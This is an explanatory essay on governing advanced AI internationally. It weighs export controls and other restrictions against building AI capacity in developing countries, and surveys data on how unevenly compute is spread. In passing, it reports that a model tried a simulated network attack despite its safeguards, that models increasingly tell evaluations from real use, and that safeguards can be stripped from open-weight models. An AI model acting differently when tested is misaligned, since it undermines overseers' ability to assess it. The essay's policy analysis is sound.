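# Restricting advanced AI or widening access to it: safety regulation and capacity-building in global governance

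## What restriction and capacity-building are, and where they conflict

Governments, companies and researchers who want to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) across borders pursue two broad aims, restriction and capacity-building. Restriction means any rule or decision that limits who may develop, obtain or use advanced AI, or how fast its makers develop it. Capacity-building means helping a country gain the computing power, data, skills and institutions to use, build, test and govern AI itself. People who favour restriction mostly fear misuse, accidents or a rival's military gains. Many governments of developing countries put capacity-building first because they expect their economies to depend on a technology they currently can neither make nor control.

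At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi spoke of the regions where capacity is most lacking, "be it compute power, talent, data, or the financial resources" (Uribe Terán, 2025, *The AI Race*). Developers need roughly these things to make an AI model, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing how they make one.

### Frontier models and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a letter, write computer code, answer a question about medicine and operate a computer, whereas a narrow system might only rank search results or play chess. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model learns these abilities without anyone programming them by hand. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of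 each connection between them is a number called a weight. During training, the developer runs examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights contain what the model has learned, and for most purposes anyone who has a copy of them has the model.

In the simplest designs, every weight is used in processing every piece of data, so the amount of calculation needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data. Developers have increased both. "Compute" is the usual shorthand for the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and for the amount of calculation they perform. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since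 2020, and the cost of training 3.5-fold. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the top speed of Nvidia's widely used H100, would need nearly 16,000 years to do that many, and 100,000 such chips running without pause would need about two months.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that the most compute-intensive stage of training a leading AI system takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A determined state can therefore train the equivalent of an older frontier model fairly cheaply,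 though by then the newest models will be more advanced.

### Using a model, holding it, being able to train one

"Access to AI" can mean very different things, and a good deal of confusion in the debate comes from running them together.

Most people who use a frontier model send requests over the internet to a data centre, while the provider keeps the weights. The provider can therefore log what customers do, refuse certain requests, fix a flaw for everyone at once or close an account. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) treats the ability to track users and watch for risky behaviour as an advantage of hosted access. But customers keep that access only as long as the provider and its government allow it. In June 2026, a US order led the developer Anthropic to shut off two of its models worldwide.

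Holding a model's weights is a stronger position. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies. A ministry or university with a copy can run the model on its own machines, keep its data at home and adapt the model to a language the developer ignored. But running a copy still takes hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state would spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars on its own infrastructure for running such models in government and critical services.

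Far fewer countries can train a frontier model. A country with that ability can choose the data, languages and safeguards, and can make a successor when the model ages. Holding only the weights means starting from other people's choices and making limited changes, such as adapting an open-weight model to a national language, which costs single-digit millions of dollars by the same estimates. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that states starting with little or no capability cannot realistically train frontier models, and that trying would take money from better uses. They recommend control over inference, the running of finished models. That seems right for most public services, which rarely need the newest system. It seems less adequate for cyber defence, where an attacker may have a better model than the defender, and they themselves call a trailing capability a floor rather than parity.

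### Where access can narrow and where it can widen

A government or company can restrict advanced AI at four main points: the chips, the training run, the weights and the use of the finished model.

The United States began with chips, restricting sales of advanced semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China from October 2022. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why chips are an attractive target. Large AI data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Officials can measure computing power, and they can withhold chips from a buyer because chips are physical objects. A few firms also dominate several steps of chip production. Data, algorithms and trained models lack these properties, since anyone who obtains them can copy them at almost no cost.

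A limit on training would cap the compute used to train a model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a privately written draft of such a limit. A US rule of January 2025 placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, so that transferring them abroad would need government permission. A new administration rescinded the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models applied to the last of the four points, the use of a model already in service. Companies also restrict use, for instance through staged access, giving a capable model to vetted users first and to others later.

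These restrictions differ in how quickly they work and how long they stay effective. A chip control works slowly because the chips a country already owns keep running, while an order against a hosted service can take effect in days. Anything people can copy tends to spread despite controls. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States classed strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s and restricted its export, but the knowledge spread anyway through academic publication and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had largely given up the controls. Open-weight models can also be copied, so they are similarly hard to control.

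Capacity-building can target compute, open weights, data, skills or institutions. For compute, Kenya is using its geothermal energy to host a data-centre campus with foreign partners. Kimi K3 is an example of a model with open weights. For data, the developers of the Indian model Sarvam trained it on Indian languages with government support. Building skills can be as modest as taking a course, and Kumar, in *From an AI Revolution to Resolution*, a 2025 article for the United Nations University, points officials from developing countries to online training in how to evaluate digital policy. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026) names France and Brazil as countries that are building institutions to test and regulate AI.

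In July 2024, governments agreed on such a list in the UN General Assembly resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, which encourages them to offer training, joint laboratories, technical assistance and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". The resolution leaves the amounts to each country and does not rank the measures. But Kumar points out that better infrastructure and data do little to include more countries in AI unless gaps in public literacy, scientific talent and policymakers' knowledge also close.

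### Conflict and overlap

Restriction and capacity-building conflict most plainly over chips. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) report in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* that Kazakhstan faced long delays in buying its first supercomputer because of US export controls on Nvidia's chips. Kazakh researchers could have used that equipment to train their own models. The same conflict can arise wherever a restriction depends on the destination, because a licensing office judges a buyer largely by where the buyer is and what might happen to the goods afterwards.

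Open weights also create a conflict, because sharing a model this way defeats later attempts to restrict it. Bengio and colleagues call open weights critical for poorer regions to take part in AI development. They also warn that users can remove safeguards from open-weight models far more easily than from closed ones, and that developers cannot force fixes onto copies already in circulation. One way to assess a release is by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This method is sensible, but Bengio and colleagues note that a series of releases that each add only a little risk can together add a great deal.

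Some restrictions take little at first from the countries that want more access. A cap on training compute binds developers near the cap, and a country with a few hundred chips is far below it. That country would lose out later if the cap held back models that would have reached its users, or if it wanted to compete at the frontier. The 2023 draft treaty includes an article meant to address this concern. The parties would collaborate "in good-faith" on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally, but the article names no sum, recipient or deadline, so developing countries would find the treaty's benefits much less clearly specified than its restrictions.

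The same compute policy tools can serve both restriction and capacity-building. Sastry and colleagues point out that a government able to direct chips away from a reckless developer can also direct them to universities, small firms or other countries.

The aims coincide most clearly in testing. One week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the British and US government institutes for AI testing published a joint assessment of its hacking ability, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. The institutes tested the model on a simulated corporate network where a complete attack took 32 steps. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Its average was 17 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. These results would be useful both to a government deciding whether to let a hospital or tax office run an imported model and to anyone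 worried about the model's misuse elsewhere. A country that learns to run such tests gains a skill and adds to the world's safety evidence without asking another country to give anything up.

Such testing has limits. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that national testing and the staff to operate and adapt the systems cost tens of millions of dollars a year, a large sum for a small state. In the Kimi K3 study, the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which an outsider can hardly do without the maker's help. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes a good result weaker evidence than it once was. Even so, a buyer who can test a model is better placed than one who must rely on the seller's claims.

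### Two sides of sovereignty

Disputes over restriction and capacity-building regularly turn into disputes over sovereignty, which traditionally means a state's authority to make decisions within its territory without control by another state. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, argues that legal authority is not enough for AI, and defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. A parliament may have the legal authority to regulate a model even if none of its officials knows how to examine it.

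Governments that invoke sovereignty may be objecting to rules made by others. When an American licensing office decides which chips a Kazakh buyer may have, Kazakhstan is subject to a rule it had no part in writing. The UN General Assembly's resolution reflects a wish to avoid this, repeatedly tying assistance to the recipient's own "needs, policies and priorities". Restriction provokes this objection most directly, but aid can too when the donor requires certain policies in return for the money, a practice known as conditionality.

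Governments may also be objecting to dependence on suppliers who can cut off service. In June 2026, Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, held a workshop on the subject. Its record, Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, describes a widespread fear that Washington holds a "kill switch" over American models. It adds that warnings of worldwide catastrophe have had little influence in many of these countries, where dependence and economic need seem more immediate, although this could change if powerful models cause serious harm across borders.

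The usual remedy for dependence is sovereign AI, meaning models, compute and data that a country controls and that no foreign government or company can switch off. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) observe in *Programmable Sovereignty* that if sovereignty means producing the technology oneself, every state except the United States and, to a lesser extent, China is dependent. Much of what companies sell as sovereign AI does not give the customer full control. Meinhardt and colleagues examined the sovereignty products of five large American firms and found that they often change the form of a customer's dependence without ending it. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, which implies that they could receive such an order.

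Gaining access to compute can also subject a country to rules set by another. The United Arab Emirates sought advanced chips and secured a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus. Woodward and Rogoyski note that in return it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. It now has a far better supply of compute than most countries, but the United States set some of the terms.

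## The moral arguments for restricting advanced AI and for sharing it

The United States attached conditions to the chips it let the United Arab Emirates buy. Defenders of those conditions have to explain why outsiders may limit what another state does with AI, while critics have to explain what claim the Emirates had to the chips. Philosophers, economists and policy researchers have published arguments for both positions.

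### Risk imposed without agreement

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts the 1954 Castle Bravo test as a case of experts overlooking a danger. American scientists expected the hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing to the explosion. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

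The islanders' position also illustrates the simplest moral argument for restriction. A powerful technology can, through accident or misuse, cause catastrophic harm in countries that had no part in developing it. The people there never agreed to the risk. If it is wrong to impose a grave risk on people without their agreement, they, or governments acting for them, may demand limits on the developer.

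Bostrom explains why a developer who sees the danger might go ahead anyway. He imagines that Manhattan Project scientists had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. They might still have tested the bomb, for fear that Germany would build one first. The rest of the world would have borne most of that risk without knowing about it.

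The premise about agreement is too strong. Cars, aircraft and power stations all endanger people who never consented, and a rule requiring everyone's consent would let any one person block anything. Restriction also harms people who never agreed to it, such as a patient whose hospital gets a diagnostic tool two years late. A more defensible premise is that people exposed to a serious risk should have some say in it and get something in return, but this also supports sharing. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) list imposing risk among the possible reasons why everyone should benefit from advanced technology, since developers may owe compensation to those they endanger. If a farmer in Malawi shares the risk of a Californian training run and gains nothing from it, either reducing the risk or increasing the benefit would help to answer the farmer's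 complaint.

### More holders, more mistakes and more misuse

Another argument for restriction is that the more parties are able to do something dangerous, the more likely it is that at least one of them will, even if they all mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show this in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose that each of N agents can take an action that would do harm, so its true value, V*, is below zero. Each agent estimates V* with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If p is the probability that a given agent acts, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. With four agents, the probability that at least one acts is about 50%.

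When any one of several actors can act alone, the most optimistic of them can decide for everyone. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, and Thomas Austin, a grazier who expected little harm, did so. Releasing a model's weights works the same way. If ten companies could publish comparable models and nine judge publication too dangerous, the tenth can still publish.

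Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position become more reluctant to act alone, for instance by holding a vote or by acting only if they think a majority would approve. In one version of their model, an agent who knows that three others face the same choice should act only when the estimated value exceeds 1, instead of zero. These remedies call for joint decisions without reducing anyone's abilities, so the curse doesn't imply that fewer parties should have the capability. The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block a worthwhile project, because the most pessimistic party then decides. The paper gives vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. A government that controls an indispensable step in chipmaking can similarly block other countries' projects.

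Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act would exclude agents who had given up the ability because they thought it unwise, as well as the millions of people the decision might affect. For frontier AI, it would exclude nearly every country. They also raise an objection to their own principle, that much progress came from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of such defiance better than its failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have offset the curse in the past.

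Another argument for restriction is that some people would deliberately use advanced AI to do harm. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He argues that any large population contains a few people who would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it, so the threat of punishment does not stop them. If a technology makes such destruction easy, a society can survive only by keeping the means from these people or by watching everyone. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

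Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question. The remedy could itself be terrible. He describes a world where everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. At $140 a person a year, this might cost less than 1% of world output. He largely sets aside the case against such surveillance. People also disagree about whether AI is this kind of technology. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) predicts that dangerous abilities will spread gradually and describes a world as vulnerable as Bostrom's as unlikely, though it leaves open the option of a pause if nobody could reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

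One of Bostrom's smaller proposals seems more useful for AI policy. He suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Laboratories would still get their DNA, much as customers of a hosted AI model get answers without holding its weights.

### What developers might owe everyone

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They open with the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who began using forceps in the early 1600s. The forceps could save mothers and babies in difficult births, but the family kept them secret for more than three generations to protect its business. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments for their claim and consider none of them sufficient alone.

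Gabriel and Kasirzadeh first argue that people have rights to things like health and education, and that where a technology is the best feasible way to secure those rights, those who control it may have a duty to help. This argument is powerful in an emergency but weakens once people's basic needs are met, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI is not yet necessary for most such needs. They add an argument from beneficence, which still applies once those needs are met, that someone who can do enormous good at little cost ought to do it. Frontier models are expensive, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost should be judged relative to the good achieved. Some moral philosophers reject this reply.

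Their next argument is that it is unfair for people's prospects to depend on the luck of where they are born. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country, and neither child has done anything to deserve their fate. Access to major technologies does much to widen or narrow such gaps. A sceptic can agree that this is unfair and still deny that people who did not cause it must put it right. Their reply to the sceptic is that global trade and investment rules bind everyone, favour rich countries and leave many people in poverty, so those who profit from the system share responsibility for repairing it.

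The remaining argument, from shared knowledge, seems the strongest for AI because it depends on what the developers did. They built their models on centuries of mathematics and a vast amount of public writing. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that people who merely benefit from a public good need not pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies do much more than benefit, since they gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it.

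Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that inventors may earn more than others, so long as they do not keep the whole benefit. Developers could share it through cheap services, free use or a portion of the profits. The claim to a share of the benefit is separate from any right to help govern the technology. Where a technology is dangerous as well as useful, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept limits on sharing the knowledge behind it and suggest providing tools and services instead. A country could therefore receive everything these arguments support without holding a frontier model's weights.

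### Domination

Hosted access does much less to address a complaint about power. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does, as with a servant whose master is kind. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to technology companies, whose algorithms can influence what people do and think, while those people have no comparable power over the companies.

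The argument also applies to states. According to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and produced all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products run). If depending on two foreign powers is itself a loss of freedom, other states can object to it even if their service has never been interrupted.

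As a remedy, *Digital Domination* recommends giving people some "counter-control" over the companies. A state could gain this without a national frontier model, through a treaty guarantee, a second supplier or a copy of an open-weight model. But a state that escapes foreign control may use its new capability to dominate its own citizens. The republican argument is therefore also a reason to restrict AI that helps authoritarian governments watch their populations, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh propose.

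### Kicking away the ladder

In trade policy, rich countries have long been accused of denying others the means they used to grow rich themselves. The German economist Friedrich List complained in the nineteenth century that Britain had grown rich behind tariffs and was kicking away the ladder by preaching free trade. Chang (2002), in *Kicking Away the Ladder*, makes the same complaint about the advice poor countries receive today. Britain protected its industries heavily between 1721 and about 1860, and the United States was the most protected economy in the world between its Civil War and the Second World War. Switzerland had no patent law until 1907 and freely copied foreign inventions. Chang infers that rich countries now press developing ones to give up policies that worked, and that this pressure should stop.

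"Kicking away the ladder" became a standard expression among negotiators at the World Trade Organization, according to a university's submission to the REF, Britain's national assessment of research. The submission also says that Brazil's foreign ministry has required its diplomats to read Chang's book since 2005. *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) argues similarly that efforts to contain AI would entrench large companies in rich countries and hold back newcomers elsewhere. Pakistan has since warned of gatekeeping in AI.

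The economist Douglas Irwin (2004), in a review of *Kicking Away the Ladder*, disputes both Chang's history and his charge against rich countries. Irwin argues that Chang shows that successful countries used tariffs but not that the tariffs made them successful, and that Chang leaves out countries that used the same policies and failed. Irwin adds that trade rules let developing countries protect selected industries.

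That last objection is weaker for AI chips, because a government can block a purchase by refusing an export licence. The doubt about causes applies better to AI. Irwin cites research finding that the United States overtook Britain mainly through higher productivity in services, with manufacturing contributing little. A country might likewise gain more from using AI throughout its economy than from training a frontier model.

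Tariffs and dangerous models also differ morally. If training a certain kind of model could cause a catastrophe, it isn't safe just because others did it earlier. But the leaders would then have to accept the same limit. A restriction that applies only to latecomers needs further justification, such as evidence that the leaders are more careful. Even an equal limit could preserve the leaders' advantage if they reached it first.

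### An illustration with 3 holders and 50

A small calculation helps locate the disagreement, though it is only an illustration because nobody knows the real probabilities. Suppose n holders of a dangerous model each independently have a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The probability that all of them avoid one is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

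| Holders | Yearly risk per holder | Total risk in one year | Total risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 50 | 0.006% | 0.3% | 3% |

The first two rows illustrate the argument for restriction. In the last row, the 50 holders also use the model for defence, such as repairing software or detecting new diseases early, which lowers each holder's probability of causing a catastrophe to about 0.006%. Fifty holders are then no riskier than three, but this requires defence to reduce the risk per holder by about 94%, which would be hard to achieve.

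Some evidence suggests that wide access can help defenders. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, point to automated tools that have long found software flaws at a scale no human can match. Anyone could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defence because defenders know their own systems best. However, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) tentatively concluded that open release favours attackers more for AI than for ordinary software. Bengio and colleagues call the balance between attack and defence uncertain and say that efforts to make societies more resilient to AI are largely untested. This evidence is far from establishing a 94% reduction or ruling one out.

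The total risk also depends on whether the holders' failures are independent. If all 50 holders ran the same model and it failed everywhere at once or nowhere, the total risk would be 0.1%, the same as for one holder, though the failure would probably be far worse. If one holder's failure made the others less likely to fail, the total would be only slightly higher than with independent failures, because it can never exceed the sum of the individual risks, here 5%. Rivalry can also raise p itself if holders cut corners to keep up with one another. Some holders may also be riskier than others. If one careless holder has a yearly risk of 1% and the other 49 have a risk of 0.006% each, the total is 1.3%, so checking each holder's security may achieve more than limiting the number of holders.

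The result also depends on the assumption that access means possession. Suppose instead that three developers keep the weights and 47 countries use the model through them. The developers can monitor use and close accounts, so suppose each customer's risk is 0.01%, a tenth of a holder's. The total risk is then about 0.8%, far below 4.9%. It falls further if the customers' defensive work also makes the three developers less likely to cause a catastrophe. On these assumptions, sharing use of the model while three developers keep the weights is much safer than having 50 independent holders, and it can satisfy the arguments for sharing the gains. But it leaves the 47 countries dependent on the three developers, which is what proponents of the argument from domination object to. Civil nuclear assistance raised a similar difficulty, because training and equipment for power stations can also help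 a weapons programme.

### Three replies in favour of safety

Some advocates of safety argue that developing countries can have both safety and growth. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that people adopt a technology when they trust it to work without harming them, and that safety measures create this trust. Kenya's mobile-money service M-PESA spread widely in part because its security reassured users. The Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines cost over $2 billion and never operated, which Wiaterek et al. attribute to neglect of local risks such as limited engineering capacity.

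These examples make a good case for testing and securing systems before use, but they do not show that a country benefits when someone else decides which systems it may have. M-PESA's security was part of the service Kenyans received, whereas an export control withholds the product. The argument also does not establish who should set the standards. LaForge warns that licensing and reporting rules suited to Brussels or Beijing could stifle young companies in Nairobi or Brasília.

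Wiaterek and colleagues also expect poorer countries to suffer most from unsafe AI because they have fewer resources to absorb a shock. In 2022 a ransomware attack struck more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies and cost the economy about 2.4% of annual output. If AI makes such attacks easier, countries with small security teams have equally good reason to want limits on what attackers can obtain and access to the best defensive tools. A restriction that keeps those tools from Costa Rica while criminals find another source would leave the country worse off. Greater exposure to harm also doesn't settle how to weigh that harm against lost opportunities. LaForge observes that developing countries worry less about misuse than about "missed use", the loss of what AI could do for farming, health and schooling.

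The most developed reply is *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, in which the policy researcher Helen Toner separates control of the frontier from control of a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. A fixed ability soon becomes cheap to reproduce, often needing only a good gaming laptop within a couple of years, so officials enforcing a permanent ban would have to watch a growing number of people with less and less effect. Toner would instead use the time between the first clear warning of an ability and its general spread, which she calls an adaptation buffer. Limited restrictions can lengthen this buffer, giving hospitals, utilities and laboratories more time to prepare.

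It is uncertain how much time restrictions would give societies to adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and widely available ones at a few months at most. They object that restrictions burden companies and users who have harmed nobody, and that governments would need ever more intrusive powers to maintain them. Yet they accept that limiting access may help in the short run. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise warn that controlling the spread of AI becomes harder as developers multiply and blocks good uses along with bad ones, and they urge societies to adapt as well. Toner concedes that very fast progress could leave too little time to adapt, and she does not expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control.

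A delay also does little for a country that cannot use the time. A ministry with no security engineers gains almost nothing from six months' warning unless somebody supplies staff, money and early access to defensive tools. Toner's proposal includes a "massive capacity-building initiative" for operators of critical infrastructure, but it does not specify which countries' operators would receive it, who would pay, or who would decide when the restriction ends.

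## How unequally compute and expertise are spread, and what that means for governance

Few countries have the chips, engineers and testers to make good use of a warning period like Toner's. The recent measurements all show this, though they differ in detail and each is incomplete.

### Where the chips are

The newest estimate of national shares, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is based on customs records. It puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report, that the researchers could use trade data because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. 何 adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but much less of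 the compute, because its buyers rely more on weaker chips, partly as a result of export controls. Recent purchases count heavily in these totals because, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, the capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months.

The United States has about 4% of the world's people, and countries other than the United States and China have about 79%. On these figures, the United States has roughly 75 times as much AI compute per person as those other countries combined, which include Japan and all of Europe.

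Policy papers often give a different split, with 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for the rest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, uses these shares in its preliminary report of July 2026. They describe the 500 largest known computing clusters in 2025, and Epoch AI had published nearly the same shares for May of that year. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which introduced Epoch AI's cluster data, estimated that the data covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

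The customs estimate probably deserves more weight, since it is newer and does not depend on owners announcing what they have built. Its weakness is hidden trade. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a Chinese total of around 2 million. Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, which would give China about 12%, close to the customs figure.

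Within countries, a few companies hold most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### What a country has on its own soil

A ministry in Lima cannot tell from shares like these whether a Peruvian developer could rent suitable chips without leaving the country. To answer that sort of question, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins went through the websites and customer pages of six large American and Chinese cloud companies in October 2023 for *Compute North vs. Compute South*. They listed every "cloud region" (a cluster of linked data centres) and noted which AI chips customers could rent there. Of 187 regions in 39 countries, 101 regions in 30 countries had such chips. The researchers called countries with chips fit for training models the "Compute North" and countries with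 chips better suited to running them the "Compute South". Most countries were "Compute Deserts", with no public cloud AI compute.

In 2025 the same team, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, widened the census in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty") to cover nine cloud companies with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the census found 225 cloud regions, and that 132 of them, in 33 countries, had AI chips. Twenty-four of those countries had chips for training. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. The 2023 census had also found older chips in Argentina, Chile and Peru, so either the companies had retired that hardware or the researchers had changed what they counted.

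Hawkins and colleagues argue that "compute sovereignty" can refer to where data centres are located, who owns them or who supplies their chips. Which countries have it depends a good deal on which meaning is used. The table combines ITPro's figures on location with The Decoder's breakdown by operator.

| | AI-equipped cloud regions located there | AI-equipped cloud regions its companies operate |
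|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| Europe | 27 (EU only) | 6 |
| Elsewhere | 57 | None counted |

The last cell partly reflects the study's design. All nine companies were American, Chinese or European, so a local provider in Jakarta or Nairobi would not have appeared. The choice of chips is narrower still, since most of the hardware in these regions came from Nvidia, and most of Nvidia's chips came from factories in Taiwan.

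The method also has a larger limitation, which OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges. It shows which types of chip customers can rent in a place but not how many chips are there. In 2023 China had 27 AI-equipped regions and the United States 22, but most of the Chinese regions offered a chip from 2017. Experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed also thought that American regions held more chips of any given type. The census therefore probably understates the American lead, though it is still the better guide to which governments have any AI data centres to regulate.

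The number of data centres in a country is a poor measure of its AI capacity. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, cites a directory listing 4,438 data centres in the United States, about 500 in Germany, 369 in China and about 260 in all of Africa. Germany has more than China on that list but only a marginal share of the world's AI clusters.

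### Money, people and users

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to AI Index figures that Cai and Guan quote. The ratio is 23 to 1, although the figures exclude government spending.

Expertise is harder to count than compute, but finished models give one indication of where it is at work. The UN panel reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Private firms made 91% of them. Contributions to open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, are spread much more widely. Cai and Guan report that regions outside the United States and Europe now contribute more than Europe does and almost as much as the United States. People who can write AI software evidently live in many countries that have never produced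 a notable model. ITPro links the shortage of compute in developing countries to the departure of talented developers for work elsewhere. A country that trains engineers but gives them nothing to work on may be paying to train people who will work abroad.

AI use has spread further than AI production. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product in a given period. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI Diffusion* that the estimate starts from anonymised data on Microsoft's products, which they adjust for differences in access to computers and in mobile use. The estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was 18.8% worldwide, 28.8% in the Global North (broadly, the rich countries) and 16.2% in the Global South, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

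Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* gives the previous quarter's figures as 27.5% for the North and 15.4% for the South. The gap grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, and news reports described it as widening. But the ratio between North and South stayed close to 1.8 to 1, and use grew proportionally slightly faster in the South.

Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns of thin coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Its figures also count someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who works with it all day. They still show that the countries with the most chips don't necessarily have the highest share of people using AI. The United States has most of the world's compute but ranks 21st in use, at 33.0%, while the United Arab Emirates leads with over 70%.

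Using AI does not guarantee a benefit either. The UN panel describes an AI system that has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease. The screening saved patients from blindness because an existing care network made sure those who needed treatment got it.

### Languages that models serve badly

The UN panel finds that AI developers and testers cover a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. It cites an estimate that over 1,000 now have the social, digital and data foundations to be included meaningfully. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that countries where most people speak a language with little training data, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access. Other features of those countries could explain part of this correlation. But use grew quickly in South Korea, Thailand and Japan in early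 2026, and Microsoft attributes the acceleration in Asia partly to models getting better at Asian languages. Japanese and Korean speakers also offer developers much more revenue and online text than speakers of Chichewa, the main language of Malawi.

Poor coverage is also a safety problem. According to the UN panel, models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Safeguards may miss harms that take a local form. The panel gives the example of a filter built around American bank fraud, which might not detect an East African scam that uses mobile money and a local language.

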